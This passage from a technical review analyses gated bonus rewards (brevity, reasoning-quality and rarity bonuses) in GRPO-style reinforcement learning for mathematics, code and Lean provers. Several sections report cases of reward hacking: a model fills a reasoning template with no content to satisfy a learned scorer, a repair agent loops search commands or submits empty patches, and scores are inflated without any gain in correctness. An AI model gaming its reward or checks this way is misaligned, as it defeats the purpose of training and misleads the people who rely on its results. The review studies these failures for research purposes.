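| | DDCA | 86.9% | 672 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

The linear penalty appears to be gated, since the only linear penalty that Peng and colleagues define gives wrong answers 0, yet GSM8K scores still dropped by 5 to 10 points. But the linear-penalty and DDCA runs differ in more than the dilution. The linear penalty used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, while DDCA used a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the mean of the other attempts. DDCA also adjusts for difficulty and uses a relative length scale. Peng and colleagues do not state the γ they used.

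One of their experiments isolates the dilution better, and its results count against their explanation. They kept the difficulty adjustment but computed the length advantage over the whole group. Accuracy was 86.5% on MATH500, compared with 86.2% for full DDCA, and 25.4% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, compared with 26.5%. Responses on MATH500 were longer, at 3,973 tokens compared with 3,248. Dilution made the responses shorten less but hardly affected accuracy. Dilution should also do the most harm on hard problems, where wrong answers are common, but the linear penalty lost the most accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark.

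### Why a negative advantage need not do harm

A standard result about policy gradients explains why the sign of an advantage matters less than it seems to. Without division or clipping, the expected update is the average of

(r − c) · ∇log π(y | x),

where r is the reward, c is the amount subtracted and ∇log π points in the direction that makes text y more likely. The probabilities of all texts always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the average of ∇log π is exactly zero. The term with c therefore vanishes. GRPO's group mean includes the attempt's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G and leaves its direction unchanged.

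If c were 0, training would push every sampled verified proof upwards. It would push the short proofs harder, and a long proof with a below-average reward would still tend to lose probability to them.

If a model writes a short proof 40% of the time, writes a long one 40% of the time and fails 20% of the time, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the mean reward is 1.2, so the long proof has a negative advantage. When the model has a separate adjustable score for each text, a small gradient step changes the three probabilities to about 41.1%, 39.5% and 19.4%. The success rate rises even though the long proof becomes less likely.

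Dilution cancels in the same way, because GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward in the group. The rewards for two correct answers still differ by γ times the difference in their lengths, and the reward for a correct answer still exceeds the reward for a wrong one by 1 − γ · length.

Comparing correct answers only with each other does more than change the baseline, because it changes the objective. For a success rate p and an average correct length L, the gated penalty has an expected reward of p(1 − γL), whose gradient is

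(1 − γL)∇p − γp∇L.

The penalty reduces the weight on success from 1 to 1 − γL, or to 0.7 if γL = 0.3. Separating the two advantages restores the weight to 1, which may be part of why DDCA works. The gated bonus doesn't cause this reduction, since its weight on success is 1 + βm.

### What can do the harm

One possible cause of the accuracy loss is the size of the penalty. In the second half of the table, the linear penalty cut GSM8K responses from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. If correct answers are about as long as the average response, that change raises the expected reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.00007. The floor condition only requires γ to be below about 0.00012 for the 8,192-token limit that Peng and colleagues used in training, so the objective alone could explain the loss even when the condition is met.

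Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model under standard GRPO with a gated brevity bonus of weight 0.3. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens. One run ended at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens, but a second run with a different random seed collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, the collapsed model could earn at most 0.596 × 1.3 = 0.77 on these problems, while the original model earned at least 0.888 even without a bonus. The reward alone cannot explain the collapse, because training moved the model to a policy that earns less of it.

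Dividing by the standard deviation is a plausible cause, since it gives all-correct groups a large influence over length whatever the bonus weight. Arora and Zanette saw accuracy drop with this division, which is consistent with that explanation. But we cannot distinguish it from other causes using two runs of Lee and colleagues' gated reward.

Another possibility is clipping, which makes GRPO ignore attempts whose probability has already moved far enough. The subtracted mean cancels only if GRPO includes all the upward and downward pushes, so the choice of baseline matters when clipping removes some of them.

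The cancellation holds on average over many groups, but each update uses only 8 or 16 attempts, so individual updates are noisy. If a few short proofs happen to appear beside a long one, that update makes the long proof less likely, even if its method is more reliable over many samples. Because the model uses the same weights for other theorems, the update can also make similar long proofs less likely there.

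### The length bias already in the loss

GRPO also favours short correct outputs when the reward is binary. Its usual loss averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. If a 20-token output and a 200-token output both have an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 1/20 in the first and 1/200 in the second. The same averaging penalises each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one.

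It also stops the subtracted mean from cancelling. If c is held fixed, the expected update is now the one that would maximise the average of (r − c)/length. With a binary reward and c = 0.5, the values are

- correct, 20 tokens: +0.025
- correct, 200 tokens: +0.0025
- failed, 10 tokens: −0.05
- failed, 200 tokens: −0.0025.

GRPO's averaging favours short correct outputs and long incorrect ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that, under this averaging, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's incorrect responses became much longer than its correct ones.

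In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the effect mild in GRPO because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. They found it much stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses and, with commonly used settings, discards more failures than successes. Under otherwise identical settings, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They correct for this by multiplying each response's loss by its length.

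Dr. GRPO, another variant, removes both the averaging by response length and the division by the standard deviation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this makes the gradients noisier. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so they all have the same weight.

If a prover reasons before it writes the proof, the averaging applies to its whole output, while a brevity bonus may count only the finished proof. A designer needs a control run with β = 0 and the same loss to find out how much of any shortening comes from the bonus.

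## Measured comparisons of gated and ungated rewards

Most experiments that train the same model with and without a gate come from informal mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a set of tests is used instead of a kernel. Both are weaker checks than a kernel, since bad reasoning can reach the right number and a faulty program can pass every test. Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind for Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or Dafny.

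In the closest Lean experiment, Kim and Yun compared training a prover on the verdict alone with training it on the verdict plus tactic scores. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05 and the rest −0.1, so a good start only reduced the penalty. With 64 attempts per theorem, the combined reward raised success on miniF2F by 2.5 percentage points and the verdict alone raised it by 1.2. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, both ended at 19%. Every tactic in a verified proof earned the same score, so the experiment did not test the effect of rewarding some verified proofs more than others. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* reports that finer rewards built from Lean's feedback brought no favourable results.

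Kim and Yun also varied the checker's time limit, which determines which proofs count as verified. A 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. A 15-second limit worked best overall, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun suggest that the tighter limits steered the model towards shorter proofs that generalise better. If so, a mild preference for fast proofs can raise the success rate.

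### A length reward with and without the gate

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 40,000 competition problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1. In the ungated version, any response of at most 4,000 tokens also received a length reward, while in the gated version only correct responses within that limit did. These runs change only which responses can receive the length reward, unlike DRPO and DDCA, which change how training compares correct answers.

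At a length weight of 1, the ungated reward breaks the floor condition, because a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward, its length reward reached the maximum within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. In the gated runs of the larger model, accuracy dipped only slightly before recovering.

They ran both versions under GRPO and under their own variant, GDPO. GRPO adds the rewards and normalises the total. With two attempts per problem, totals of 0 and 2 then give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, so an answer that is both correct and short gets no larger an advantage than one that is only correct or only short. GDPO normalises correctness and length separately, adds the weighted results, and rescales the sums over the whole batch. Under GDPO, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages twice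 as large as totals of 0 and 1.

This also stops the bonus weight from cancelling out when every attempt succeeds. If four of eight correct answers are short, a weight of 0.25 gives advantages of ±0.25 before the batch rescaling, which scales every group by the same factor.

But GDPO can give brevity more weight than correctness, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which magnifies whichever reward is rarer. If 4 of 8 answers are correct and 2 of those are short, being correct adds 2.0 to an answer's advantage and being short adds another 2.3.

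The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the share of responses over the 4,000-token limit in brackets. Before training, the model scored 68.0%, and 54.2% of its responses exceeded the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, ungated | GRPO, gated | GDPO, ungated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.3% (10.7%) | 68.8% (0.2%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| 0.75 | 67.8% (1.0%) | 70.0% (14.6%) | 68.7% (0.5%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
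| 0.5 | 68.7% (0.9%) | 70.4% (17.1%) | 68.6% (0.5%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 70.6% (20.2%) | 69.3% (1.6%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

The gate helped most on AIME, the hardest of the five. At a weight of 1, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. The share of over-length answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO. This is expected on hard problems, because wrong answers no longer lose reward for being long and only the few correct attempts create pressure to be brief.

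Under GRPO at the same weight, the gated version's accuracy was about one point lower on three of the other four benchmarks and unchanged at 53.2% on the fourth, which is why the two averages are equal.

Liu and colleagues claim more than their results support when they write that the gate forces the model to maximise the prioritised reward first and will "completely alleviate" its tendency to optimise the easier one. At a weight of 1, gated GRPO still left AIME accuracy below the model's 55.4% before training. Cutting the gated weight from 1 to 0.25 raised GRPO's average accuracy by 2.3 points, which suggests that brevity was still competing with correctness. The theory predicts this, since the earlier bound guarantees only half the best attainable success rate at a weight of 1.

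The experiment has no run trained on correctness alone, so it cannot show whether the gated bonus lowered accuracy compared with no bonus. The starting model is a poor substitute for that baseline because every run also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens during training. The gated and ungated runs also differ in response length, so some of the gated runs' higher accuracy may come simply from having more room to reason.

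Another of their experiments complicates the advice to leave out the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With the division, 76.3% of the model's outputs had the right format, and without it none did. The division probably helped because it enlarges format differences in groups whose attempts tie on correctness. The same enlargement can put success at risk when the secondary reward is for brevity.

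### Learned scores for reasoning

Length is easy to measure, but quality scores for style or readability often come from another model, which the prover can learn to exploit. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReCode*, using a score for the reasoning that precedes a program. They had a large model write reasoning for coding problems, then produce improved and deliberately damaged versions, and trained a smaller model to rank them. On 219 manually checked pairs, their 7-billion-parameter scorer ranked the better reasoning higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

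Their reward is the sum of a format reward, a reward of 1 for passing every test, and the reasoning score, which lies between 0 and 1 and counts only if the program passes. For comparison, they trained a model that always received the reasoning score. Its score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while its programming performance stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly along with performance and stayed moderate. Over 500 steps, the ungated version did worst on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

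Unlike Liu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues also trained a model without the gated score. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on their code benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on tests and format alone, and 58.5% with the gated score added. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the gated score also produced 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without it, although the reward had no length term. The scorer had learned to give higher scores to reasoning without redundant steps, which may explain the shorter outputs.

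The same scorer raised a mathematics model's average from 48.0% to 51.5%. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed at 83.0%, and the gain on AIME 2024 was two problems out of 30. A different reward model with the same gate produced weaker results in code, so the choice of scorer still matters when only correct programs can receive the score.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. The model reads a problem and a faulty program, then writes a test with an input and an expected output. The test succeeds if the input makes the program go wrong and the expected output is right, and the model earns a reward of 1 for each. A learned scorer also rates each reasoning step from 0 to 1, and it agreed with human-checked labels on 77% of steps.

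The three versions with this score used the same model, data, scorer and algorithm. Success means achieving both goals on the 437 evaluation tasks.

| When the reasoning score counts | Correct expected output | Both goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81.69% | 25.17% |
| Always | 78.26% | 23.34% |
| If either goal is achieved | 80.32% | 24.03% |
| Only if both goals are achieved | 84.21% | 27.69% |

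Using the ungated score gave worse results than using no score. One response from that run had the required section headings, but only "Logical flaw." under the first and nothing under the others. The scorer was trained on real reasoning and could not reliably judge such a template.

The differences are small in absolute terms. The ungated run solved 8 fewer tasks than the run without a score, which could be chance, and the fully gated run solved 19 more than the ungated one. The evidence that the gated score helps compared with no score is stronger, because Gan and colleagues tested this with two model sizes on three benchmarks, and success rose in all six cases. They tested the ungated score in only one of those cases.

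### Gates that open too early

The third row of that table shows the risk of a partial gate. Achieving one goal with a perfect reasoning score earns 2, as much as achieving both with a score of 0. The full gate prevents this, since success earns at least 2 and anything less earns at most 1. Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate that multiplied the reasoning score by the fraction of tests passed. It performed better than no gate but worse than the strict one. In Lean, giving a style bonus to any file that compiles would be a similar mistake, because a file with a gap in its proof can compile.

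Sun and colleagues show how much damage an ungated reward can do when success is very rare. Their software-repair model gets up to 15 turns and can earn up to 0.4 in each for correct formatting, working tool calls and the choice of tool. If these rewards are added together, 15 harmless turns earn 6, or 4 after the penalty of 2 for never submitting. A model that submits a non-empty patch after five turns earns only 2 if the patch fails the tests. A working repair earns 10, but the model repaired about one program in 500.

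Gated Reward Accumulation, a method from Sun and colleagues, withholds the small rewards when the outcome reward is too low. Without this gate, the model learned to run a text-search command repeatedly until it ran out of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% in 100 training steps. With the gate, the share rose to 93.8% after 75 steps and then fell to 80.6%.

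The share of issues solved stayed at 0.2% throughout. According to the description of the experiments, the gate opened for any non-empty patch, whether or not it worked, so it did not specifically reward repairs. Even non-empty patches became only slightly more common, rising from 19.6% of attempts to 22.4% at step 75. At that point about three-quarters of submissions were empty, up from just under 60% before training. The penalty for an empty patch was smaller than the penalty for failing to submit, so the model had mostly learned to submit empty patches.

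Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. Submissions and edits fell to zero when the threshold never withheld the small rewards. When it withheld them unless the repair worked, submissions and edits improved more slowly than with a gate that required only a submission. An early gate can help a weak model reach the stage where success is possible, but the model then needs a stricter gate to reward success itself.

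### Scoring only the groups that fail

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the gate by using a learned score only when every attempt in a group is wrong and the verdict therefore gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Training uses the verdict alone for mixed groups, and the score also stays off when all attempts are correct, so this gate cannot make a model prefer one correct answer to another. It is meant to help the model learn from hard problems. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 45.6% of the training problems in MATH initially produced only wrong answers.

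The method gives each reasoning step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then normalises these sums within the group. Adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. This protects against tricks that inflate the scores of all attempts equally, but not against tricks that appear in only some attempts.

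It also favours attempts with many steps. Suppose two failed attempts have 10 and 5 steps, and every step scores 0.8. The opening step gets 8 in the longer attempt and 4 in the shorter one, while the group mean is 3.7. Training then reinforces the opening of the longer attempt much more strongly, although its steps are no better.

The table gives accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The averages cover these three benchmarks and three others.

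| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Verdict only, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
| One learned score per answer | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| The same, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Learned scores per step | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| The same, with the gate (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

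Removing the gate did a lot of harm, but it also removed the proof checker's verdict from training. The comparison therefore shows that a learned score is a poor replacement for the verdict, and is weaker evidence about the effect of adding such a score to the verdict.

Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement over GRPO of about 20%, which is the average of the relative gains on the six benchmarks. The benchmark average rose by 3.0 percentage points, and about 70% of that rise came from AMC. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the improvement without any learned score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

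They found clear signs of gaming in the model trained on the learned score instead of the verdict. It averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but 0.03 on a second scorer, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Each model got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this test, so better-looking reasoning on hard problems had not yet produced more correct answers.

### Which harms the gate removed

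In the runs by Liu, Fan, Gan and Sun and their colleagues, failed attempts could easily earn the ungated reward, for example with a short answer, a plausible template or another search command. The gate prevented this. How much the gate helped depended on how often the model succeeded. On MATH, where the model in *GDPO* already got 94% right, the ungated length reward did no visible damage, but in software repair the ungated reward ended almost all useful work. This fits the earlier bounds, which allow an ungated bonus to eliminate success entirely when success is rare.

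An ungated reward is less dangerous if failed attempts cannot earn it so easily. Liu and colleagues started with a gated length reward and added an ungated reward for programs that run without errors. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of four programming benchmarks, but under GDPO it fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

The bonus still influenced training among accepted outputs. A gated reasoning score distinguishes between correct programs that get the same test result, and Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage because groups in which every program passes still provide a training signal. Gating does not remove the scorer's mistakes, however. With the kernel as the gate, a prover could not earn a style bonus for a false proof, but it could still learn to write verified proofs that merely look good to the scorer.

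The gains in success over a reward with no bonus came from scores for reasoning, which may help a model find correct answers. A brevity score for finished proofs has no such obvious benefit, and the experiments with a length reward lack the run needed to test for one. Their over-length rates also combine correct and incorrect responses, so they do not show how much shorter the correct responses became.

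## How a gated bonus changes exploration

A prover learns only from the proofs it writes, so a bonus that changes those proofs also affects which theorems it can prove later. A gated bonus has no direct effect on a theorem the model has never proved. Once verified proofs appear, a brevity bonus shifts probability towards the short ones and can make other methods rare. Because the model uses the same weights for every theorem, a preference for short proofs learned on easy theorems can carry over to hard ones that need long proofs.

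### Before the first verified proof

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, with or without a gated bonus. At a success rate of 0.1%, every attempt fails in about 97% of groups of 32.

Under standard GRPO, the bonus has no effect unless a group contains at least two verified proofs. A single verified proof among 31 failures gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.57, whatever its bonus, because the group's standard deviation grows in proportion to the proof's reward. At a success rate of 1%, about 28% of groups of 32 contain at least one verified proof, but only 4% contain two or more.

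The gate therefore does no direct harm at this stage, but a requirement imposed too early can. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes training on informal mathematics with a reward of −1 for any answer in the wrong format. Many starting models could not yet follow the format, so they were penalized even for correct answers. The model learned the format but not how to solve the problems, and it eventually collapsed.

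But the gate doesn't help a model find a correct proof either, and other rewards may not help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a path-finding task on a graph with ten branches of ten nodes. The model never found a correct path. Ordinary training failed, and so did two methods that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts. Even when a stronger model supplied non-zero scores for about half the steps, the outputs often degenerated into repetition. Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem without changing the reward.

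Adding easier problems to training does not always help a model solve harder ones. *POPE* (2026) reports that mixing 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones did not make the hard ones more solvable.

### Rank bias under the binary reward

Once a model can prove a theorem, training may reinforce its usual proof and neglect other proofs, even without a bonus. He et al. observed this in Lean when they trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. Plain GRPO clearly improved pass@1 through pass@16 on 200 held-out theorems. But with several hundred attempts per theorem, the trained model did worse than the model they started with.

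To find out why, He et al. ranked the attempts in each group by their probability under the untrained model, then checked which verified proofs training had made more likely. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the least likely. They call this rank bias, and they reproduced it in a toy problem with 128 possible actions.

The optimiser is one suspected cause, since GRPO's formula gives every verified proof in a group the same advantage. Sampling frequency may be another. Suppose a model writes one verified proof 40% of the time, another 1% of the time, and thousands of different failures otherwise. Suppose also that a group of 32 contains the common proof 13 times, the rare proof once and 18 failures. Each copy of either proof earns 1 − 14/32 = 0.5625 above the mean, so the common proof receives 13 times as much total advantage as the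 rare one.

If the model has a separate adjustable score for each text, the common proof's score rises in proportion to 13/32 × 0.5625 = 0.229, and the rare proof's in proportion to 1/32 × 0.5625 = 0.018. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the common proof's growth pushes every other text down by about 0.092 on the same scale, which is more than the rare proof gained. With a step size of 0.1, the common proof goes from 40% to about 40.5% and the rare one from 1% to about 0.993%. A real network shares weights between texts, so its updates are more complicated, but equal advantages clearly do not guarantee that every verified proof becomes more likely.

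### A bonus for unlikely proofs

The remedy that He and colleagues propose is a gated reward. They rank all G attempts in a group from most to least likely under the current model and set

r = V · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G).

With G = 32, a verified proof gets a reward of about 0.76 if it is the most likely attempt and 1 if it is the least likely. Failed attempts get 0 whatever their rank. In the terms used earlier, this is a gated penalty of weight 0.25, equivalent to a gated bonus of weight 1/3.

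Suppose a group of attempts has two verified proofs, one the most likely attempt in the group and the other the least likely. The binary reward gives both an advantage of +3.87. With the penalty, the most likely proof gets +3.27 and the least likely gets +4.40.

He and colleagues drop groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed before they apply the penalty, so that rank alone never drives an update. A verified proof can still get a negative advantage, contrary to their claim that dropping these groups leaves the verdict to decide the direction of every update. If 31 of 32 attempts succeed and the failure is the least likely attempt, the mean reward is 0.85, so the likeliest proof, which earns 0.76, gets a negative advantage.

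The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved with 32 attempts. Each run went through the theorems once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

| Training | Update passes per batch | KL strength | Penalty on likely proofs | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 7,707 |
| Plain GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | No | 7,860 |
| More passes | 2 | 0.10 | No | 8,008 |
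| More passes | 3 | 0.10 | No | 8,006 |
| Penalty | 1 | 0.10 | Yes | 8,023 |
| Penalty and more passes (full recipe) | 2 | 0.10 | Yes | 8,065 |

The full recipe solved 205 more theorems than plain GRPO, but only part of that gain came from the penalty. A run with the same KL strength and number of passes but no penalty solved 8,008 theorems, so the penalty added 57, or 0.6% of the total. He et al. give no error estimates for these counts.

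Extra passes help for a related reason. The first pass can push common proofs to the clipping limit, so later passes act mainly on the rare ones. A batch takes roughly 190 seconds with one pass, and each extra pass adds about 70 seconds, while the penalty adds almost no time. A control run with only the stronger KL penalty hardly improved on the untrained model's pass@N.

On the held-out theorems, the penalty raised pass@N substantially for large N but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. With the penalty, the number of different proofs fell at first and then recovered, whereas in the other runs it kept falling.

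He and colleagues then trained with the full recipe on about 11,000 theorems and compared the result with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained from the same starting model. On miniF2F-test, the starting model solved 47.1% of theorems with 32 attempts and 49.2% with 128. The model trained with the recipe solved 48.8% and 50.6%, and DeepSeek's solved 49.2% and 51.2%. The recipe therefore gave a small gain over the starting model but none over ordinary reinforcement learning, although the two trained models also differ in their training data.

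Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the comparison with the same starting model and 200 held-out theorems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL strength 0.10 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with the penalty on likely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |

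The penalty on likely proofs kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and nearly all of the starting model's pass@256. But the run with this penalty used 32 attempts per theorem and a weak KL penalty, while the plain GRPO run used 4 attempts and no KL penalty, so the difference may not come from the reward alone. α-DPG, in the last row, uses no bonus. It trains the model towards its own starting distribution with the failures removed, and α controls how strongly the model concentrates on the most likely proofs.

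Other gated bonuses also favour variety. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus to correct answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and reports gains in pass@1 and pass@N. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives correct answers a bonus for tokens the model was uncertain about. Both methods also change the reward for wrong answers, so their results don't isolate the effect of the gated bonus.

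A gated bonus can widen or narrow exploration, depending on what it rewards. A bonus for unlikely proofs may partly cancel a bonus for brevity when the two are combined. Each extra token multiplies a proof's probability by a number below 1, so long proofs tend to rank as unlikely.

### How a brevity bonus can crowd out other methods

A brevity bonus can strengthen rank bias when the model's usual proof is also the shortest, or weaken it when the short proof is rare. As training continues, probability shifts from long proofs to short ones.

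This need not matter for a single theorem, because replacing every long proof with a short one leaves pass@N unchanged if p stays the same. But the model may stop using a method that other theorems require.

Direct evidence about brevity comes from informal mathematics. In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that optimising for short answers quickly reduced entropy, a measure of how varied a model's next-token choices are. Their method penalises length only in correct answers and encourages high entropy on hard questions. It gave better pass@N than optimising for length alone.

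Their results are weaker evidence that brevity lowers accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the length penalty alone changed single-attempt accuracy by less than 2 points on each of six benchmarks. It also shortened answers less than their own method did. On AIME 2024, the penalty alone reduced answers from 10,382 to 9,517 tokens, while one version of their method reduced them to 6,824. Their method changes both the length penalty and the entropy incentive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

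Most measurements of lost proof variety in Lean come from training without a brevity bonus, although Gu and colleagues' proof-shortening model also lost diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues counted the tactics and lemmas used in 256 attempts at each theorem. Models that used a wider range generally had higher pass@256 but lower pass@1. On one theorem, a model trained with GRPO produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. After plain GRPO, the model also failed to solve some hard theorems that the starting model had sometimes proved.

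Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, reports a larger loss. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 42 of the 244 theorems in miniF2F-test with 32 attempts and the same number with 64. When Burton varied the opening tactics and hints in the prompt, the model solved 60 with 64 attempts.

This result needs caution because 42 theorems is only 17% of the benchmark, while He and colleagues measured 49% for the same model with 32 attempts. Something in Burton's set-up apparently held the model back, and the varied prompts may have fixed that problem rather than restored lost variety. Burton blames reinforcement learning for the collapse because the base model proved no theorems, but this comparison leaves out the intermediate supervised model, which already solved 47% in He and colleagues' tests.

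### Habits carried from easy theorems to hard ones

Suppose a model can start any proof in two ways, with a short call to an automated tactic or with a long structured argument. On 80% of theorems, both always work. On the rest, only the structured argument can work, and it succeeds 10% of the time. If the model cannot tell which kind of theorem it has, the binary reward favours the structured argument. A gated bonus with β = 0.5 reverses this if short proofs score 0.5 and long ones score 0:

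- always use the short call: 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00
- always use the structured argument: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The short call gets more reward whenever β exceeds 0.05. As training shifts the model towards it, the hard theorems become harder to recover. If the model uses each method half the time, its success rate on a hard theorem is 5% and its pass@32 is 81%. If it uses the structured argument only 5% of the time, pass@32 falls to 15%. Most groups for that theorem then contain only failures, which provide no signal to reverse the shift. The gate cannot restore the model's ability to prove a theorem it has stopped proving, although it does no direct harm to learning on theorems the model has never proved.

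The example assumes the model cannot tell the theorems apart. A model that recognises a hard theorem can keep using long arguments there. DDCA weakens the length penalty on hard problems, but this does not fully remove the risk, because the model may still learn to favour short arguments from the easy ones.

Habits can transfer in this way even without a length reward. When Prakash and Buvanesh added two-branch graphs to the training set, their model often explored only two branches on the ten-branch graphs and failed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, training on a single easy problem mainly strengthened internal features associated with short, immediately solvable reasoning.

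In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a binary reward on problems weighted towards easy ones. On AIME 2025, its average output fell from 21,090 tokens to 10,604, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.0%. A second stage of training on harder problems raised accuracy to 70.0% and shortened the average output to 9,368 tokens.

The length limit in training may have shortened the model's answers more than the easy problems did. Training cut every response off at 16,384 tokens, less than the model's original average on AIME 2025, so long answers often earned no reward. Writing shorter answers also helped on some hard problems. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 4.6% to 35.8% in the first stage.

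Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, also blame easy problems for excessive shortening. They gave a reward of 0 to any answer over 4,000 tokens, and answers in one run settled at about 2,000 tokens. By then, all of the model's attempts were correct on about 40% of the problems in a batch. When they dropped problems where every attempt was correct or every attempt earned 0, the model's answers used more of the 4,000 tokens.

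Their explanation is that the model overfitted to the easy problems. But a group of all-correct answers has zero advantages under this reward, so the model could not have learned brevity directly from those problems once it always solved them. It may have done so earlier, while it still failed some attempts, or the easy problems may have left too few useful groups in each batch.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a counterexample, a model trained with a length penalty on GSM8K's grade-school problems. On AIME 2024, its answers became only slightly shorter and its accuracy rose. Habits learned on easy problems can therefore carry over to hard ones but do not always, and none of these experiments used a formal prover.

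### Charging for the proof or for the reasoning

When a prover reasons before writing a proof, the effect of a brevity bonus on exploration depends heavily on whether the reasoning counts toward the length.

Suppose a model reasons for 10,000 tokens and then writes a 200-token proof. If the bonus is b = 1 − length/16,384 and length includes the reasoning, halving the proof raises b by 0.006, while halving the reasoning raises it by 0.305. The bonus then mostly rewards shortening the reasoning, where the model tries approaches, notices errors and starts again. If only the proof counts, the model can search longer without lowering the bonus, and can use extra reasoning to shorten a draft before submitting it.

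A prover that writes its proof directly, like the one trained by He and colleagues, works out its approach as it writes. A penalty on proof length therefore also discourages intermediate steps that might have helped it succeed.

A model can sometimes reason less without doing less useful search. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, examined how answer length related to accuracy in models before any length training. Length mattered most for questions that a model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. On these, accuracy was highest when the answer was about as long as the average correct answer, or slightly shorter, and lower when the answer was much shorter or longer. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length.

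A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with an ungated penalty on reasoning length came to write shorter answers at every level of difficulty. Its accuracy also improved on many questions that it had previously answered correctly 25% to 50% of the time. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same penalty later began to write longer answers again, mainly because its incorrect answers got longer.

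The training algorithm also affects how much a model keeps exploring. In the *DLER* experiments, clipping often removed updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to introduce a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit to keep these updates, filtered out uninformative groups and normalised advantages over the whole batch. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers became over 70% shorter without losing accuracy.

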